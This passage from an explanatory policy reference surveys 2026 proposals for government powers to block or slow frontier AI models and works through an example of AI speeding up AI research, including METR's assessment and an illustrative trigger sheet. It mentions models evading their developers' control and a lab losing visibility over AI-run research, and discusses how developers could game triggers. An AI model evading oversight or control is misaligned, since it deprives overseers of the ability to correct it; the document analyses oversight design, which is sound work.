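A blueprint from OpenAI would handle delay in the opposite way. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the government's evaluator could not block a model under that plan, and that a developer could release one if the evaluator missed its deadline. If the agency were understaffed, the MONITOR Act would hold back safe models, while OpenAI's plan would let dangerous ones through. There are only about five frontier developers, so a government could probably afford enough evaluators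 to limit either problem.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release and before internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes a separate emergency power for a "serious and immediate danger".

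The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, limit how fast a developer's models improve or the inputs used to develop them. The center could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Unlike a fixed danger threshold, a limit on the rate of improvement leaves time for tests and safeguards even when nobody knows where the danger begins. But such a limit is hard to enforce, because equal gains in a capability score may not reflect equal gains in capability, and developers can use better algorithms to improve their models without more inputs.

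Most of the draft would not apply for 18 months. At the 2026 pace of releases, a company could release three more models in that time. The emergency power would start almost immediately, but until the rest applied, the Secretary would probably have to use it without most of the testing system meant to show when it is needed. Congress could fix this by starting the tests first and leaving the detailed standards until later.

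Two narrower bills would supply missing parts. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Developers would need that ability to carry out an order to suspend a system. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have the center track how far AI systems can develop their successors, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides. That would provide a signal, but someone would still have to set a threshold and decide what action should follow when it is crossed.

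### Anthropic's leaked draft

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The bill would let the government block a model only over an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. An outside evaluator that found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The department could then block the model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington to order it, and no other agency could suspend the model.

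The draft's figures, which attracted most of the headlines, are almost the same as those in SB 53 and the July FRONTIER Act. The critics' better objections concern the court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that a block might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

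Evaluators could also certify themselves under the draft, and Bullock expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. State legislatures and courts would lose the ability to suspend a model over catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought the draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a dangerous model.

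I think the draft's worst fault is the order of events, because the model would stay in use while the judge heard the case.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would challenge the restriction after it took effect. Senate negotiators were discussing a similar sequence in September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

Anthropic's spokesperson said the draft represented proposals the company had advocated since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some other complaints.

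The spokesperson's account is only partly right. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) listed court enforcement as an option. It also suggested temporary restrictions when danger is imminent, which would end if a court did not uphold them. It said governments should explore licensing evaluators, and it opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. A bill with those temporary restrictions could preserve the judge's role without leaving a dangerous model in use during the case. Hashim does consider the leaked draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

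### Proposals to slow development

Amodei's November plan would legally require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one. It would also give the government power to block risky training. The wait requires no finding of danger, so it would apply even when evaluators cannot measure what a model can do. It is long enough to repeat METR's usual evaluation several times, but much too short to settle a question like the one about biological risk that Anthropic left open after nine months. Someone would also have to define "much stronger", and a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in smaller steps.

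On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which has weaknesses as a sole measure. Putting the burden of proof on the developer makes sense when the evidence is unclear, because the developer holds most of it. But an agreement among companies doesn't settle who would reject inadequate safeguards. The SAFE AI draft's limits on growth could give such an agreement legal force.

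### Objections to these powers

Some critics think regulators lack the tools to use such powers well. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry objections to an "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing duties in the June discussion draft. Even a supporter of that draft, writing in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, argued for licensing private evaluators partly because the necessary tests do not exist yet. However, immature tests are a weak reason to delay legislation, because evaluators need time to build them and agencies need time to hire.

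Others worry that a Secretary of Commerce, who is a political appointee, could abuse the power by threatening one company's product and leaving a rival's alone. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to consult the department's head of AI security but could ignore the advice. Hashim criticizes Anthropic's draft as the work of a company that a "capricious" executive branch had already targeted, but such a company has reason to want a judge involved.

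Anthropic's framework offers some protections against favouritism, including holding equally capable models to the same standard. It also suggests letting the agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant risk, and never on its own assessment. That would make favouritism harder, but it would also prevent the agency from acting on a danger the outside evaluator missed.

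The June withdrawal weakens the argument that passing no law prevents abuse. Officials removed two models from the market without any AI statute, so companies already face broad official discretion. A narrow law that required written findings, expiry dates and a quick hearing could restrain officials more than current law does. The July FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still use export controls by giving a different reason, so courts would have to examine whether that reason was genuine.

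Companies that ask for regulation also attract suspicion. When Amodei called for blocking powers in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". The July FRONTIER Act partly avoids this problem by requiring continuing outside assessment only of developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Small rivals would therefore be exempt from the Act's heaviest duty.

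### The laws and proposals compared

The FRONTIER Act row describes the July text.

| Instrument | Signal | Threshold | Who decides | Burden of proof | Speed | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Safety incident | Often actual death or injury | No one can halt a model | State must prove a violation to win a penalty | Report in 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Model stays in use |
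| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | Safety incident | Often actual death or injury | No one can halt a model | State must prove a violation to win a penalty | Report in 72 hours | Model stays in use |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Training compute, evaluations, incidents | 10^25 operations for coverage; serious concern of systemic risk for required safeguards | European Commission | Commission must substantiate its concern | Reports in 2 to 15 days under the code; no deadline for the Commission | Model stays on the market |
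| June 2026 withdrawal | None set by an AI law | None set by an AI law | Commerce Department | None set by an AI law | 3 days after the launch of Claude Fable 5 | Model stays in use |
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluator's referral or other evidence | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary must justify the order | Referral in 72 hours; no deadline for the Secretary | Model stays in use |
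| MONITOR Act | Planned release of an advanced model | Approval standard | New Commerce Department regulator | Developer must obtain approval | Before release | No release |
| SAFE AI draft | Government tests, growth in capabilities or inputs | Government standards; serious and immediate danger for emergency orders | Secretary of Commerce; the center for growth limits | Developer must meet the standards; government must find an emergency | Emergency power almost at once, most other measures after 18 months | A block still needs a decision |
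| Anthropic's leaked draft | Evaluator's report and the department's own case | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Federal judge | Commerce Department must persuade the judge | Report in 72 hours, then a court case | Model stays in use |
| Amodei's wait | A new model | Much stronger than before | Set by law | No proof of danger needed | 60 to 90 days | Model cannot help build the next one until the wait ends |
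| Altman and Brockman's limits | Perplexity, as a suggested yardstick | A series of agreed limits | Developers, by agreement | Developer must show adequate safeguards | Before passing each limit | Developer stays below the limit |

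## A worked example: AI that speeds up AI research

The 2026 record on AI that speeds up AI research is detailed enough to try out the whole method. AI models now help to build their successors, and better successors may help more. As research speeds up, regulators have less time for every step of a response. Under the timing rule, triggers that were well placed last year may now be too high.

The other danger is that people stop understanding the work. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic has warned investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" and find them hard to control as Claude does more of the company's research.

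Under the decision rule, weak evidence is enough to start keeping full records of what AI does in a laboratory, because the burden is small. Slowing the research is a much greater burden because it also delays useful work, so it should wait for a trigger. However, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* quotes Anthropic, itself a developer, as saying that more time to deal with the technology would probably be a good thing.

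### Anthropic's threshold and its changes

Until February 2026, Anthropic had two thresholds for automated research. The lower one was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model reached it, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The higher threshold was the ability to compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year. Version 3.0 of the company's policy kept only the higher threshold, as Williams and Freund explain, and turned the written case into a recommendation for the whole industry.

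This removed the early threshold. Anthropic seems to recognize the gap, since its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) notes that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter duties, may be sensible.

By July the company had also reworded the threshold that was left. It now counts as met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It also counts as met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate, under these conditions:

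- The new rate is double both what the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- The trend seems likely to bring still greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate squares a year's growth. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, a ninefold gain overall. A year at double the rate would bring a gain of about $9^2 = 81$ times. Doubling the rate is a much stronger condition than doubling each researcher's output, because faster researchers still have to wait for training runs and some of their ideas still fail.

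The new baseline probably made the threshold harder to reach. The pace of progress on Epoch AI's index had already nearly doubled in 2024, before AI was doing much research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress accelerated on three of four measures and links this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. Anthropic therefore had a good reason to compare new progress with the faster recent rate. But anyone who had based a trigger on the February wording would have had to notice the change and adjust for it.

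### The August risk report

At the start of 2026, outsiders had little evidence of how much AI was speeding up AI research. A trial in early 2025 had found that experienced programmers' tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR (2026) wrote in February that programmers were probably faster with AI by then, but that its new data were very weak evidence of how much faster. Lower pay had changed who took part, and METR could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR objected that the company had overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up before full automation, and asked for more leading indicators.

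Anthropic's next report came out in mid-August and described its models as of 15 July. The company said AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). SiliconANGLE reported that the company was also "less confident" of this than before.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw a private version in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. The public wording, "less than 2", was accurate, but it could also describe 1.2, and a regulator would prepare very differently for 1.2 than for 1.97.

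Anthropic's measures also differed on how far ahead its best internal system, Model 2, was. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. On the general capability index, it was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. A regulator watching only the general index would have missed the large gain on the research test. The research test is also noisy, since Mythos 5 scored lower than its predecessor.

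Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic had no plan to release Model 2 but was not slowing its development work in general. A trigger that applied only to released models would not have covered Model 2.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR examined the question from inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff, who interviewed about 15 employees and studied records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. It did not ask to test the unreleased models itself. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

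METR's main calculation used Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. METR compared how fast the company's scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they had risen from March 2024 until then. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Considering all the evidence, most of the team estimated a speed-up of about 2 on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

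The result depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic may have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make the later rise look bigger. If its normal pace was 20% faster than the records suggest, the 1.9 figure falls to about 1.6. METR's estimate was 1.4 when it included other developers' models. METR thought Anthropic's earlier figures might be too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

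METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Its rough guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, which implies that Anthropic's pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times its earlier pace. In informal polls, staff reported a far larger effect, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This difference is a good reason not to use such polls as a trigger.

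*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the parts of METR's assessment they would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue: estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models.

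In its companion review of 5 November, METR agreed that the July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, concluded from the assessment that the threshold now appeared to have been crossed.

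### The declaration of 10 November

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe its risks to investors. It revised the description twice in about two weeks. On 26 October it warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened and said it might "imminently" meet its threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

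A day earlier Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and said that the model did not seem to have met the threshold, though it was unsure. That is compatible with the later statement, which is about where the company's research is heading rather than about a single model. A well-designed trigger for this risk counts expectations, because by the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, the research behind them has already been done.

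The response is much weaker than the threshold. Anthropic's policy calls for comprehensive logs of critical AI development work, ambitious security projects, systematic alignment tests and reports with outside review. These plans are useful, but the policy's table of thresholds sets no deadline for them and requires no pause. Zinner could find no announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom. The company said it was still evaluating the implications.

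### Helping researchers and replacing them

Other evidence suggests that AI is not yet doing the research alone. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". Lorica notes that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and gains on those tasks may not carry over to deciding what to try next.

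For now, AI mostly helps people do more. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of it came from AI.

This evidence counts against full automation more than against a doubled pace. A laboratory can move twice as fast if AI runs the experiments while people come up with the ideas and make the important decisions. Regulators therefore need separate triggers for the pace of progress and for AI's ability to work without people.

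### An illustrative trigger sheet

The sheet below is an illustration written for this reference when all the 2026 figures were already available. No regulator or company has proposed it.

| Signal | Alert level | Action level | Time between checks | Response delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace: how fast a developer's best models improve, including internal ones, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.5 times | 2 times, observed or expected | 3 months | 3 months |
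| Substitution: score on a test of how well a model could replace the developer's researchers | 60% | 80% | Every major model | 3 months |
| Autonomy: contributions that AI makes by itself to the most important parts of training | Staff describe early signs | An outside evaluator confirms a highly significant one | 3 months | 3 months |

Each level leads to an action that somebody has to take, following the ladder template.

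| Level reached | Action | Responsible person | Deadline | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any alert level | Full logs of AI's research work, access for outside evaluators, and a start on stronger safeguards | Developer's head of safety | 30 days | Compulsory on day 31 |
| Any action level | The developer stops using its newest model to build a successor for 90 days | Regulator's director | 30 days | The hold starts on day 31 |

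The three-month response delay allows one month for the decision and two for the developer to move its research onto older models and for inspectors to confirm the move. The hold would stop the newest model from speeding up research further while the safeguards catch up, but it would not undo the existing acceleration, because the older models also help.

The timing rule sets the trigger levels for pace. Suppose the regulator wants to act before the pace reaches three, when progress that used to take a year would take four months and could fit between two of Anthropic's reports. The pace went from one to about two in the year to October 2026, so suppose it doubles every 12 months. If the regulator checks every three months and needs another three to respond, the trigger must be at most $3/2^{6/12} \approx 2.1$. If the pace doubles every six months, the trigger falls to 1.5. These growth rates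 are guesses, because METR estimated the average pace for the whole year, not how it changed during the year.

The levels for substitution and autonomy are cruder than the one for pace, since nobody knows what substitution score would be dangerous and staff may disagree about what counts as an early sign of autonomy. These two signals are included because they can fail in different ways from the pace signal. To protect all three against gaming, the regulator should fix the baseline for pace in advance, vary the questions in the substitution test, and let outside evaluators choose which staff to interview.

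A single fixed exercise would have been a poor substitute. On one optimisation task that Anthropic gives each new model, Claude Opus 4 made the code three times as fast in May 2025 and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Winsome Marketing. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to make it about four times as fast. A trigger set at that human level would have fired well before anyone had evidence of a doubled pace, and it would have tested a skill that is only a small part of research.

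### The sheet against the 2026 dates

The next table applies the sheet to Anthropic, as seen by two imaginary regulators. One sees the company's internal evidence as it arises, and the other sees only what the company and outside researchers publish.

| Date in 2026 | Evidence | Regulator with access | Regulator without access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Private figures imply a pace of 1.97, and Model 2 scores 62.8% on the substitution test | Alerts for pace and substitution | No trigger |
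| Mid-August | Anthropic publishes Model 2's score, but says only that the speed-up is below 2 | Alerts continue | Alert for substitution |
| Late September | Anthropic estimates a speed-up of at least 1.5 when it releases Claude Opus 5.5 | Alerts continue | Alert for pace |
| By 29 October | Researchers describe "signs of life" to METR | Alert for autonomy | Alerts continue |
| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment, with a pace of 1.9 | Alerts continue | Alert for autonomy |
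| 10 November | Anthropic says it expects a doubled pace | Action | Action |

With access, the first alert comes a month earlier and the alert for pace more than two months earlier. The first alert starts the slow work, which took up to 20 months for Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, so without access any new safeguards would also be ready a month later. The delay would have been longer if Anthropic had published nothing about Model 2, which it did not plan to release.

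Access does not bring the action forward. Both pace estimates fall just short of two, so the hold starts only because Anthropic declared what it expected. This is a serious weakness in the sheet. Anthropic's declaration set off no automatic restriction, so it had little reason to avoid making it. A developer that knew the same declaration would remove its newest model from its laboratory for 90 days would have a strong reason to declare a slightly lower expectation.

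### Other levels and delays

Small changes to the sheet move the action against Anthropic by months, or remove it. These dates are for the regulator with access.

| Version of the sheet | Action level reached | Response working by |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 10 November 2026 | 10 February 2027 |
| Action at a pace of 1.9 | 15 July 2026 | 15 October 2026 |
| Action unless the developer can rule out a pace of 2 | 15 July 2026 | 15 October 2026 |
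| Action only on an observed pace of 2 | Not by early December | No date |
| No preparation after the alert, so the response takes 20 months | 10 November 2026 | July 2028 |

Lowering the action level from 2 to 1.9 brings action forward by 118 days. METR's confidence interval for the pace runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so a difference of 0.1 is far too small to measure and should not determine whether a regulator acts in July or November. A better fix is to require the developer to rule out a pace of 2. By its own private account, Anthropic could not do so in July, and under this rule it would have gained nothing by staying silent about its expectations. The rule would cause more false alarms, but these are easier to tolerate with a 90-day hold than with an indefinite one.

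The dates also assume that the regulator checked on 15 July. With quarterly checks, it might not have seen the July figures until mid-October, only three weeks before METR published. With monthly checks, it would have seen them by mid-August at the latest, but an index that changes only when a company finishes a new model may not have a new reading every month.

A different choice of comparison could have kept the pace signal from triggering. On METR's estimate of 1.4, which includes other developers' models, Anthropic would not have reached even the alert level in November. The substitution signal is just as sensitive to where the alert level is set. At 50%, Mythos Preview could have triggered an alert in April, if Anthropic had run the test by then, while at 65%, Model 2 would not have triggered one.

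If a response takes 20 months, no trigger level can detect acceleration early enough. With the pace doubling every year and checks three months apart, the trigger would have to be set at $3/2^{23/12} \approx 0.8$ times the baseline pace, so it would fire before there was any acceleration to detect. A developer therefore has to start work on safeguards that take this long to prepare without waiting for a signal.

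The sheet looks better than it is because its levels were set in hindsight. Somebody setting them in January would not have known that the July readings would be 1.97 and 62.8%. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. A regulator who relied on that forecast might not have included a doubled pace on the sheet at all. The record also covers only one company in a single year when research probably did speed up, so it cannot show how often the sheet would raise a false alarm. A fairer test would be to publish the levels now and keep them unchanged until the 2027 figures arrive.
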